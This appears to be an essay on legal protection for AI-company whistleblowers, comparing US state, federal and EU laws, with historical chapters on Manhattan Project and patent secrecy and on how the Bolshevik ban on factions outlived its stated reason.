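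Illinois's whistleblower law, like New York's, covers substantial and specific dangers, although Sayidali and colleagues call New York the exception among states. The Illinois Whistleblower Act has covered these dangers since 2025, so staff there have that protection regardless of what SB 315, the state's frontier-AI law, provides.

Congress could displace some of these state protections. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated privately would pre-empt (override) SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft lets states address whistleblower laws (statement in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The draft would also require developers to maintain whistleblower protections,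 according to *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* (Business Today).

If Cimino is right, California's ban on retaliation would remain but protect fewer reports. The draft would override state rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and incident reports. Companies can't violate state duties that no longer apply, so employees would lose much of SB 53's second ground for a report, which has no threshold. Section 1102.5 would partly make up for this, because it also protects reports of federal violations, and a company that ignored its safety plan might be breaking the new federal law. Employees could still report a catastrophic danger.

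Stanciuc (2026) reports the promised revisions in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, but the ones Cimino described concern outside evaluators and the power to shut down a model, not the provisions on staff.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had published a different draft in June, the Great American AI Act. It would protect whistleblowers but bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Generally applicable laws would survive, which should protect New York's labour law and Illinois's Whistleblower Act. SB 53 is at greater risk because it was written for frontier developers, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could pre-empt all three state frontier laws. Trahan is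 now reworking its successor, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws that are less strict than the federal bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Three disclosures

Suppose a researcher assesses catastrophic risks for a large developer. The company promises in its published framework to do red-teaming before each launch, and she has good evidence that managers skipped it. She could report this to a regulator or to a journalist. She also worries that a planned model could be impossible to supervise because it would do much of its reasoning without writing it down. This design is lawful, and she considers messaging a safety researcher at another organisation about it.

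| Disclosure | California SB 53 | EU Directive | Federal bill, if passed | New York labour law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test, to a regulator | Yes, because the company broke its framework. | Yes, if she reasonably believes that it breached the AI Act. | Probably, if the company left a specific danger unaddressed or broke federal law. | Yes, if she reasonably sees a substantial danger or a breach of law. She normally has to try to notify the company first. |
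| Skipped test, to a journalist | No. | Only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger or an earlier report that got no adequate response. | No. | No. |
| Lawful but risky design, to an outside researcher | No. | No. | No. | No. |

Of these four laws, only the European and British ones can protect the disclosure to a journalist, and the British one does so only on strict conditions. None protects the message to the outside researcher, though it may be the most sensible of the three disclosures. Someone who isn't sure whether a design is dangerous would naturally ask an expert before contacting the Attorney General, but under American law she is safer contacting the Attorney General first. Unless her employer has authorised the conversation with the expert, as Anthropic has for METR, she risks her job by checking her facts. OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 showed staff that this risk was real.

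### Dangers that break no law

If the researcher took her worry about the design to a regulator instead, the EU Directive would not normally protect her, because it requires a breach. New York's law and the federal bill could, if the danger was substantial and specific enough. SB 53 could too, but only if she reasonably believed that the harm might pass the catastrophic threshold.

That threshold can exclude the risk with the higher expected cost. A hypothetical cyberattack with a 2% chance of causing $1.5 billion in damage has an expected cost of $30 million, while one with a 90% chance of causing $500 million has an expected cost of $450 million. SB 53 could cover a warning about the first, if 2% counts as a material risk, but would not cover the second as a catastrophic risk. thezvi sees the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted them lower, and an industry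 that wanted them higher. He adds that July's attack on Hugging Face would not have met them. But an employee who had warned about it beforehand would have needed to show only reasonable cause to fear harm on that scale.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. But courts do consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. A federal appeals court set out those factors in 2008 in the case of Teresa Chambers, a chief of the US Park Police. The government had dismissed her after she told the Washington Post that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. She won her job back in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal. Chambers could name particular roads with too few officers, but a researcher who fears what an unreleased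 model might do in three years has less concrete evidence, and a judge might call the researcher's fear speculative.

### Proving the reason for a dismissal

Retaliation is hard to prove because employers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for speaking out. SB 53 makes this easier by dividing the burden of proof. The employee must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal, even if it was not the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

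Suppose managers dismiss the researcher six weeks after her report, citing her use of an unapproved messaging app. She has to show only that the report contributed to her dismissal, not that the app was a pretext. The company then has to show that it would have dismissed her for using the app even if she hadn't made the report.

But she does have to connect the report to the people who dismissed her. The anonymous channel protects her from retaliation but also deprives her of evidence that it happened, because they can reply that they never knew the report was hers. Under European law she has less to prove. Once she shows that she made a protected report and suffered a detriment, the court presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did.

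These rules apply only after a lawsuit begins. For a year or two, the whistleblower's colleagues may see only that she is gone, and many cases settle without a public finding.

### Proposals and objections

AIWI wants three additions to the federal bill. The first would bar employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports, and is modelled on the SEC regulation at issue in the 2024 complaint against OpenAI. The second would let courts intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, as they can under SB 53. The third would let staff make public disclosures when other reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

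Companies have legitimate concerns about trade secrets, but these carry less weight when employees report to a regulator. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires the Attorney General to strongly consider trade secrets and security before passing them to other agencies. Since 2016, federal law has also shielded people who disclose a trade secret to an official in confidence solely to report suspected lawbreaking. That immunity has the usual gap, because it does not cover reports about dangers that are lawful. Closing the gap would not make trade secrets public, since the reports would still go to officials in confidence.

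Security is a more difficult objection. A state office may be easier to hack than an AI company, and a detailed report could describe a flaw that attackers could exploit. The law could reasonably require staff to use a secure channel and to send no more technical detail than the complaint needs. For example, a report that managers skipped a test usually needs no code.

Both objections are strongest against AIWI's proposal on public disclosure, since nobody can take a secret back once a newspaper prints it. An employee in a hurry may also decide too soon that official channels are futile. The EU Directive already protects some public disclosures despite these risks. Congress could write narrower conditions, for example by protecting employees who reveal that a company skipped a test but not those who publish its model's design.

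Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that the federal bill would require good faith, not proof that anyone broke the law. A sincere but mistaken researcher would therefore keep her protection, and her mistake would mostly take up an investigator's time. If the law protected only people who turned out to be right, she would need to finish the investigation herself before reporting anything, probably without access to the records. An employer might fear that a poor performer facing dismissal will file a report to make it harder to fire her. The reasonable-belief test should defeat a baseless report, and a company that had already documented her poor work would have a good defence.

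## Atomic secrecy after the Second World War

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted speech, even by people who had never signed a contract or worked for the government, whereas California's SB 53 limits what an AI developer may forbid its staff to say. The Act's secrecy rules grew out of emergency measures in the race with Germany to build an atomic bomb, but they stayed after Germany and Japan surrendered in 1945. The government also ordered inventors to keep thousands of patent applications secret during the war, but it lifted most of those orders by the end of November 1945.

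### Physicists who chose silence

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who later became one of the army's most persistent critics, was an early advocate of atomic secrecy. The historian Spencer Weart writes that only Szilard had been concentrating on nuclear energy and secrecy for over five years. In January 1939 Szilard learned that German chemists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released neutrons, they could split further nuclei, and this chain reaction might make a bomb possible. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard describes trying to persuade physicists in America, Britain and France to keep any evidence of such neutrons from Germany.

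Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

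By March both Szilard and Fermi had detected the neutrons. They sent papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal to delay publication, but then Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published the same discovery. Szilard wanted to keep withholding the papers, reasoning that Joliot would have to cooperate eventually because the Americans could read his results and he could not read theirs. Fermi thought this no longer made sense. The head of the department, George Pegram, decided to publish, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew the results. Szilard had told that physicist himself, under a pledge of secrecy.

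Secrecy returned in the spring of 1940, when Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which would help show whether a graphite reactor could work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi gave way. Over the following months, American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee of physicists before printing them.

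Withholding Fermi's graphite measurement probably helped. German physicists measured graphite themselves, got a discouraging result and mostly turned to heavy water, which was scarce. They might have corrected their mistake if they had seen Fermi's figure. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and took this as a sign that the Americans were working on a bomb.

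The scientists had largely agreed to this secrecy, knew what they were withholding and could expect to publish later. In February 1940, Szilard had asked the *Physical Review* to delay publishing his own paper on graphite and uranium. The army declassified the paper after the war.

### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project, the army's programme to build the bomb, in September 1942. He compartmentalised the work strictly, much as OpenAI later did with its project tents. Besides guarding against spies, he had factories to build and run, and most of the people in them did not need to know what they were making. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) notes that he regarded the scientists' work as crucial but as only one of many critical components.

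Groves allowed freer discussion at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb under J. Robert Oppenheimer. Klaus Fuchs, who worked there, gave the design to the Soviet Union. His own job gave him access to much of what he passed on, so his case is only limited evidence for compartmentalization.

Groves distrusted Szilard from the beginning. In October 1942 he drafted a letter asking the Attorney General to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history published by the US Energy Department's scientific information office. He dropped the idea only after a hasty telegram from Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. In June 1943 security officials recommended ending surveillance of Szilard. Groves refused, despite what he called "the barrenness of the results". He reasoned that one letter or telephone call every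 three months would be enough to pass on vital information, which meant that surveillance could not have cleared Szilard even if he was innocent.

Szilard argued that compartmentalization had slowed the work even before Groves arrived. At Columbia, his group studied chain reactions while Harold Urey's group studied how to separate the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, and too little information passed between them. Szilard's group had made the measurements that could have shown that separated uranium would make a small bomb, but no one there drew that conclusion. A few British physicists, who were free to discuss both subjects, reached it. The American government learned of it from Britain in mid-1941.

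That is a good example of how compartments can delay work, though they weren't the only cause. By Szilard's account, nobody in the United States ran an experiment on a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. The physicists were waiting for $6,000 that a government committee had promised them.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

By the spring of 1945 some of the scientists were worried about how the government would use the bomb. Gest recalls in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* that staff held meetings in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, to discuss the politics of atomic energy.

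In Chicago, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard finished a report on 11 June. The Franck Report argued that other countries would be able to build atomic bombs within a few years, however carefully America kept its secrets. It said a surprise attack on Japan would therefore start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. The committee proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land. Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Days later, a panel of four scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton, told the government that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war.

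Szilard then wrote a petition to President Truman. The first version, reproduced in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked Truman to rule out using the bomb at that stage of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, and Szilard rewrote it to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July, the day after the first atomic test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

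Szilard and 69 others signed the final version, according to the list in the National Archives. Szilard gave the number as 67 that August, and a letter from the following June gives it as 64. The signers included an assistant director of the laboratory and many junior chemists and research assistants, as well as the physicist Eugene Wigner.

Szilard (1945), in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, wanted scientists to go on record, though he did not claim that the petition was likely to work. He pointed out that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's crimes, even though protest would have put their lives at risk. The Chicago scientists risked only the "displeasure" of some of the people in charge.

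In a counter-petition, some of Szilard's colleagues at Oak Ridge argued that soldiers were part of the nation too and that the government should use the bomb at once if it would save even a handful of American lives. They also objected that his petition had endangered the project's security and that everyone might now feel free to broadcast an opinion.

Groves could reasonably object to the petition on security grounds. It stated in its first paragraph that the army had atomic bombs, and Szilard had sent copies of the earlier version to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. But security was no reason to keep the petition from Truman, who already knew about the bomb.

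Szilard sent the petition through official channels. It passed from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District for the army, and then to Groves. The order to bomb Japan went out on 25 July. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves did not forward the petition to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

Groves was also looking for a way to punish the petition's author, Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, about a meeting Szilard had requested with Cherwell in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* explains that Groves could have brought charges if Szilard had mentioned secret information at that meeting. Two later lists in the same government file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and, for many of them, give the date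 their employment ended. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers' job titles, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate. The labels make that plausible, but the lists alone don't show that anyone lost a job for signing.

### From Germany to Japan to the Soviet Union

The original reason for secrecy was the fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The petition pointed out that Germany's defeat had removed that danger. But Japan was still fighting, so the army could defend the secrecy rules as a way to preserve surprise and end the war quickly.

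When Japan surrendered, Colonel Nichols wrote to Szilard that the end of hostilities "does not in any way alter" the limits on information. Scientists could repeat only what the government had already announced. He warned that loose talk could "jeopardize the future of the nation", but did not name an enemy.

In August, Szilard got the army to agree to stop treating the petition as secret, and he sent it to the journal *Science*. The army then reversed itself, asked him to classify the text again, and told him that publishing it would violate his employment contract with the University of Chicago. It added in a telephone call that he might also break the contract if he published any article on the problems raised by the bomb without the army's approval.

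The petition contained no technical secrets. In his complaint to the university's chancellor, Szilard wrote that the army's definition of "Secret" included information that might be "injurious to the prestige of any governmental activity". The government itself had published the Smyth Report, a substantial technical account of how the project made the bomb. Szilard had warned against publishing it. He was willing to keep quiet while the government tried to negotiate international controls, but said he would not submit to coercion.

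By June 1946 the War Department seemed willing to let the signers publish the petition. The Franck Report had appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the month before. Both documents were meant to influence a decision made the previous summer.

The Soviet Union then became the main reason for secrecy, although for Groves it may have been a reason all along. He testified in 1954 that within about two weeks of taking over the project he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. He said this at the height of the Cold War, and he may have remembered his early suspicion as firmer than it was. But if he was right, the secrecy rules had a second purpose that few of the scientists who joined to beat Germany knew about, and Germany's surrender was never going to end those rules.

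### Restricted data

In the autumn of 1945 many scientists campaigned against a bill that they feared would leave atomic research under military control. They largely won that argument, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. They had much less success on secrecy. An early version of the Act had a section on disseminating information, but Congress rewrote it to control information after the public learned in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had obtained atomic secrets.

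The Act created a category called "restricted data". It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" (quoted in a Physics World review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*), as well as the production of fissionable material and its use to generate power. This information stayed restricted unless the Commission decided it was safe to publish. Wellerstein points out that one could read the law to mean that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", no matter who discovers it or where. On that reading, a physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own might be forbidden to publish it.

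There was a serious argument for restricted data, since ordinary classification depends on an official noticing that a document is dangerous. According to D'Agostino (2021), the thinking was that the bomb's threat to humanity is so singular that keeping it secret requires a special legal category. But the definition of restricted data covered power stations as well as weapons, and secrecy around weapons also limited what the public could learn about decisions to build and use them.

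In 1979 the US government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and no access to restricted data. The government eventually dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the questions of whether information Morland could uncover had really been secret, and whether the lawsuit itself had revealed it.

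Despite the secrecy, the American monopoly lasted only until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The Franck Report had predicted something like this. According to Los Angeles Review of Books' *To the Grave*, members of Congress discussed the test in a secret meeting and debated whether they could ever trust scientists. They took the test as another reason to suspect the people who knew the secrets, though it could have led them to doubt whether secrecy worked.

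Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build reactors, and the Commission released much information on civilian nuclear power. The category of restricted data survived both this change and the end of the Soviet Union. Its defenders can now cite the danger that more states or terrorists will build bombs. This is a good reason to keep weapon designs secret, because a working design remains dangerous whoever the enemy is. Shapin, reviewing Wellerstein's book, is harsher about the wider American classification system that grew up around the bomb. The system cost almost $17 billion in 2016, and he thinks people have largely forgotten its ultimate justification.

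### The Oppenheimer hearing

In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to begin a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against it, but Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead.

In December 1953 Oppenheimer received a letter from Nichols, by then the Commission's general manager, suspending his security clearance. Most of the charges concerned Oppenheimer's links with communists in the 1930s and 1940s, but the last cited his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, including advice the Commission itself had requested in 1949. Nichols wrote that the allegations raised questions about Oppenheimer's truthfulness, his conduct and "even your loyalty".

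A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found that he was loyal and had been discreet with secrets, but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The majority said it was not punishing him for an opinion, but it found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future work. It also noted that the programme could have started sooner with his enthusiastic support.

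The case also involved a real security matter. Oppenheimer admitted that in 1943 he had lied to army investigators about a friend's approach to him on behalf of the Soviet Union. The commissioners upheld the decision by four votes to one. The majority based its ruling on his character and associations, and said his views about the hydrogen bomb played no part. But officials had known most of the damaging facts for years and had cleared him anyway. The main changes since then were the disagreement over the hydrogen bomb and the shift in the political climate.

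The standard for clearance had also changed. In 1943 Groves cleared Oppenheimer to run the army's bomb laboratory over the objections of his own security staff. In 1954 Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer under his interpretation of the 1946 Act, and the government judged Oppenheimer too risky even to consult.

Secrecy rules also made it harder for Oppenheimer to defend himself. His lawyer had no clearance and had to leave the room when the board discussed classified matters. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in 2022 the US Energy Secretary annulled the decision, calling the process flawed.

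### Patents that came out of secrecy

On 1 July 1940, Congress gave the Patent Office the power to order inventors to keep their inventions secret if disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". Inventors who disobeyed risked losing their patent and, from 1941, up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. They had no right of appeal. By the end of the war, the office had issued about 11,200 orders, affecting about one patent application in 25. The orders covered radar and cryptography, but also synthetic rubber and fuel production.

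*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) describes how the patent secrecy orders ended. During the war, any one of four reviewing agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would release it. Officials tended to "play it safe". On 30 August 1945, two weeks after Japan announced its surrender, a new Patent Commissioner, Casper Ooms, called the agencies together. They agreed to cancel every order on 30 November except those that an agency asked to keep. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, most on nuclear energy.

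Because nearly all the secrecy orders ended on one day, Gross could study the effects of secrecy. He found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives and left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which had stayed secret. He first compared firms' patenting before and after the war. Firms that had received orders on a larger share of their wartime applications in a field were more likely to stop patenting in that field, and this effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without wartime research contracts from the government.

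Gross then measured how often later patents cited the secret ones, compared with patents of the same type and year that had not been secret. An invention that became secret in 1941 might stay hidden for four years, but one from early 1945 for less than a year. Among inventors without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940. Most of the gap came from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the original. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up work in these fields without suppressing the ideas permanently.

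Gross found no such effect for government contractors. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers, which may explain the difference.

These results leave out some early follow-up work, because patents did not list citations until 1947. A firm that stopped patenting may also have gone on inventing and kept its inventions secret. Gross thinks reduced research is more likely, because large firms, which can more easily rely on trade secrets, reacted less.

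The orders seem to have kept information from the public. New technical words from the titles of secret patents became markedly more common in books from 1945. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, while about 10% of terms from other new patents did. This evidence can't show whether foreign spies learned of the inventions.

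### Why one rule lapsed and the other became law

The defeat of Germany and Japan explains part of the difference, because they could no longer use a radar patent against American forces, while an atomic bomb would be useful to any future enemy. But cryptography and radar also mattered after the war, and the War Department wanted to keep some inventions in those fields secret.

The way officials ended the orders probably mattered just as much. Congress had tied the Patent Office's wartime power to the duration of the war, so officials had to decide what to do with the orders when peace came. Ooms's arrangement made release the default if an agency did nothing for 90 days, whereas under the wartime procedure inaction would have kept the information secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, information stayed secret until the Commission released it.

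Patent secrecy also had influential opponents. Companies wanted to sell their inventions and feared that foreign competitors would reach the market first. Even officials who ran the programme worried that permanent secrecy would drive inventors away from the patent system and slow technical progress. The Patent Office's normal work was to publish inventions, so it lost little by giving up the secrecy orders. In atomic energy, the government owned most of the technology, and few companies were waiting to sell it. Scientists objected, but many, including Szilard, accepted that technical details of the bomb should stay secret.

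The new Commission, by contrast, had a legal duty to control information. Rindzevičiūtė (2023) explains in *H-Diplo|RJISSF Roundtable 15-11* that Wellerstein calls nuclear secrecy a "regime", meaning the ideas, activities and organisations through which people try to put secrecy into practice. After 1946 that regime had its own staff, clearances and penalties.

The Patent Office kept its wartime power to issue new secrecy orders until the emergency formally ended in 1952, and by then Congress had made the power permanent in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Unlike the wartime rule, the act let inventors appeal and made each order expire after a year unless an agency renewed it. Between 2005 and 2015 the office issued 1,171 secrecy orders across 5.8 million applications, or about one for every 5,000.

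## Why temporary rules persist

After the Second World War, American officials ended most patent secrecy orders on a set date. Russia's ruling Bolsheviks set no end date when they banned factions inside their party in March 1921. They passed the ban during an armed revolt that was over within days, but the ban lasted for decades and Stalin used it to expel his rivals.

### The resolution "On Party Unity"

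The party's Tenth Congress met in Moscow from 8 to 16 March 1921. Macnair notes in *1921 turning point* that the civil war looked won by then. But at the start of the month the garrison at Kronstadt, a naval base near Petrograd, had elected a new council and made demands that included free speech. The party was also quarrelling over who should run industry. The Workers' Opposition, led by Alexander Shlyapnikov, wanted a congress of producers to elect the managers of the whole economy. Lenin told the delegates that the disagreements verged on a split.

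Lenin responded with a seven-point resolution, printed in his *Preliminary Draft Resolution Of The Tenth Congress Of The R.C.P*. It argued that enemies of the government were using the party's disagreements to encourage the Kronstadt rebels. Point 6 dissolved every group formed around a platform, or shared political programme, and threatened anyone who disobeyed with immediate expulsion. The version the congress adopted, *On Party Unity*, also required party organisations to tolerate no factionalism.

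Members could still criticise the leadership, but they had to take their proposals straight to the party's leading bodies. They could not first discuss the party's general line in a group that shared a platform, so members with the same complaint could not meet to draft it together. The congress rejected an amendment that would have sent disputed questions to general meetings and the press.

Point 7 was secret. It let the Central Committee, the party's governing body between congresses, expel its own members. Expulsion required a two-thirds vote at a special meeting of full members, alternates and the Control Commission, which handled discipline. Lenin put the meeting at 47 people, so if everyone attended, 32 votes could remove a leader whom 694 congress delegates had helped to elect. He admitted the party had never given its Central Committee this power, and said he hoped not to use it.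 A delegate named Kiselyov objected that Lenin had compared the clause to mounting machine guns. Lenin apologised for the word and said nobody intended to shoot anybody. Kiselyov and Shlyapnikov both died in Stalin's purges in 1937.

The revolt was probably not the only reason for the ban. *The Tenth Congress of the R.C.P.(B.)* (Lenin, 1921) reproduces his notes for a meeting with supporters of his platform in the trade union dispute. The meeting took place no later than 9 March. He planned a ban on factions, a threat of expulsion, a team of speakers to push both through the congress, and a bureau to lead the group, which itself closely resembled a faction. The notes don't mention Kronstadt. That proves little, since everyone at the meeting knew about the revolt, but Lenin clearly also wanted to defeat the Workers' Opposition.

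### How Stalin used the secret clause

The Red Army took Kronstadt on 18 March, two days after the congress closed. That August Lenin tried to use point 7 against Shlyapnikov, who had criticised government policy at a party meeting, and narrowly missed the two-thirds majority he needed.

By January 1924 Lenin was dying, and Leon Trotsky and others were accusing the leadership of running the party bureaucratically. At a party conference that month, Stalin read point 7 aloud and asked the delegates to publish it, remarking that members had forgotten about it (*Thirteenth Conference of the R.C.P.(B.)*, Stalin, 1924). Someone asked why he was including it if there was nothing to fear. "To remind you," he answered. Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, an ally of Trotsky, said Stalin was intimidating the party.

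Stalin also interpreted the ban more broadly and gave a new reason for it. Trotsky had accepted a ban on factions but wanted to allow looser groups, and Stalin replied that there was no real difference between them. He said the party needed to be "a veritable party of steel" because capitalist countries surrounded it. Unlike the Kronstadt revolt, this encirclement was likely to last for as long as anyone could foresee. Stalin made democracy inside the party depend on peace abroad, growing industry and a more cultured working class, but he did not say how much of each would be enough.

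*Resolutions and Decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union* (2022) includes the decisions of joint meetings that acted against the opposition in July 1926 and October 1927. Grigory Zinoviev had been Stalin's partner against Trotsky in 1924, but the October 1927 meeting expelled both Zinoviev and Trotsky from the Central Committee, and the party expelled them altogether a few weeks later.

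### Whether Lenin meant the ban to be temporary

In *The Revolution Betrayed*, which he wrote in exile in the 1930s, Trotsky said that the party's leaders had regarded the ban as an exceptional measure, to be abandoned as soon as the situation seriously improved. He had supported the ban in 1921 and then become its best-known victim, so he had good reason to remember it as temporary. He also says that the Central Committee applied it very cautiously at first, which is hard to reconcile with the attempt to expel Shlyapnikov within five months of the ban.

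Lenin's words at the congress only partly support the claim. He used "exceptional" and "extreme" to describe point 7, the power to expel Central Committee members, rather than point 6, which banned the groups and has no end date. The resolution says that unity was particularly essential "at the present time", which suggests a passing need, but it also describes the party as surrounded by a ring of enemies.

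The best evidence for Trotsky's view is Lenin's reply to David Ryazanov, who wanted the congress to condemn any future election of delegates by platform. Lenin called this excessive and impracticable. He said that delegates might have to stand on rival platforms if a question as serious as the 1918 peace with Germany arose again, and that one congress could not bind the next. But he did not say when groups could form again or who would decide. Nor did he propose lifting the ban at the 1922 congress, the last he attended.

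Historians disagree partly because they view Lenin differently. Vadim Rogovin, a Russian historian sympathetic to Trotsky, stressed that the same congress called for wide discussion and free criticism. The anarchist writer Murray Bookchin accepted that the ban was described as temporary, but found no sign that Lenin would ever have repealed it. Schapiro (1955), in *The Origin of the Communist Autocracy*, thinks the facts lend little support to the broader view, encouraged by Trotsky's writings, that things were different under Lenin. Lenin seems to have justified the ban by a crisis that he hoped would pass, without writing the rule to expire when it did.

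A company has less power over its critics than the Bolshevik party had. By 1921 the Bolsheviks had suppressed most rival parties, so an expelled member had no legal opposition to join. Members could not easily leave a post either, since the congress rejected Shlyapnikov's resignation and ordered his group to stay in their jobs. An engineer who dislikes OpenAI's rules can work for Anthropic, hire a lawyer or talk to a newspaper, and the worst her employer can normally do is dismiss or sue her. The ban is therefore poor evidence of how harshly a company will treat its critics, but it is more useful for showing how a rule can stay in force while the reasons for it change.

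### Passing on an arbitrary norm

In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*, Jacobs and Campbell (1961) tested how long a norm lasts after the people who started it have left. They used an optical illusion in which a still point of light in a dark room seems to move. People judging without prompting thought it moved about 4 inches. The experimenters put newcomers into small groups with confederates, who secretly worked for them and reported distances of around 15 or 16 inches. After each round of 30 judgements, the longest-serving member left and a new person joined. This continued until the group had replaced all the confederates, and then everyone who had heard them.

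The exaggeration lasted about four or five generations after the last confederate left, and then estimates returned to about the level of groups that had never had a confederate. Jacobs and Campbell had expected the exaggeration to last longer. It faded because newcomers relied partly on the group's estimates and partly on what they saw themselves. If each generation kept 60% of the exaggeration (an invented figure), an extra 12 inches would fall to about 7 after one replacement and to less than 1 after five.

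Weick and Gilfillan (1971) tested whether the effort a norm demands affects how long it lasts. In *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture*, members of a group each chose a number without talking, and the numbers had to add up to a target. The first members of some groups learned an easy strategy, and those of other groups learned a harder one that worked just as well. The experimenters then replaced members one at a time. Groups dropped the hard strategy by about the fourth generation, but the easy one was still in use after eleven.

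This fits OpenAI's decision to loosen its project tents after staff complained that the tents slowed development. A confidentiality clause hinders few employees on an ordinary day, so on this evidence it should last much longer than a rule that slows everyone's work.

Lynne Zucker used three versions of the moving-light experiment in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977). In the first, she told participants only that they would be judging alongside another person. In the second, she told them that they belonged to an organisation, and in the third she also gave the senior member the title "Light Operator". Over three generations, the exaggerated estimates of the light's movement faded most in the first version and hardly at all in the third. People who had learned the estimates from a Light Operator also kept to them better a week later, and resisted more when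 a new confederate gave much lower ones.

The title gave its holder no power to punish anyone, so participants seem to have treated an estimate as more factual because it came from someone who held an office. A new employee who is told by the legal department that "we don't discuss test results" may accept it in much the same way, though a laboratory experiment with three generations of participants is very different from a career.

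All three experiments concern habits and beliefs, which disappear once people stop repeating them. A written rule can last without being repeated. Stalin said party members had forgotten point 7, but its text was still available when he wanted it. Some DeepMind staff also seem to have forgotten or never noticed their lifetime ban on criticism, but it stayed in their contracts.

### Four ways a rule can outlive its reason

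People who gain from a rule have a reason to defend it. Trotsky thought this explained the Bolshevik ban on factions, which suited officials who wanted a party that was easy to administer. If he was right, an old rule's defenders should mostly be the people who apply it, and the rule should fall when they lose power or it starts to hurt them. Zinoviev fits this fairly well, since he helped enforce party discipline against Trotsky, then joined him in opposition once Stalin had turned on both. In a company, managers should be the strongest defenders of a ban on criticism, and perhaps think differently of it after they resign.

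A new threat can also replace the old one, so that the rule stays the same while its stated reason changes. Stalin went from citing Kronstadt to citing capitalist encirclement, and the US Army went from citing Germany to citing the Soviet Union. But the new threat may be real. The Soviet Union did have hostile neighbours, and a confidentiality rule written against a rival company may also help against spies. A reasonable test is whether anyone would adopt the same rule today for the new reason alone. A limit on access to model weights would probably pass, but a lifetime ban on criticism would not.

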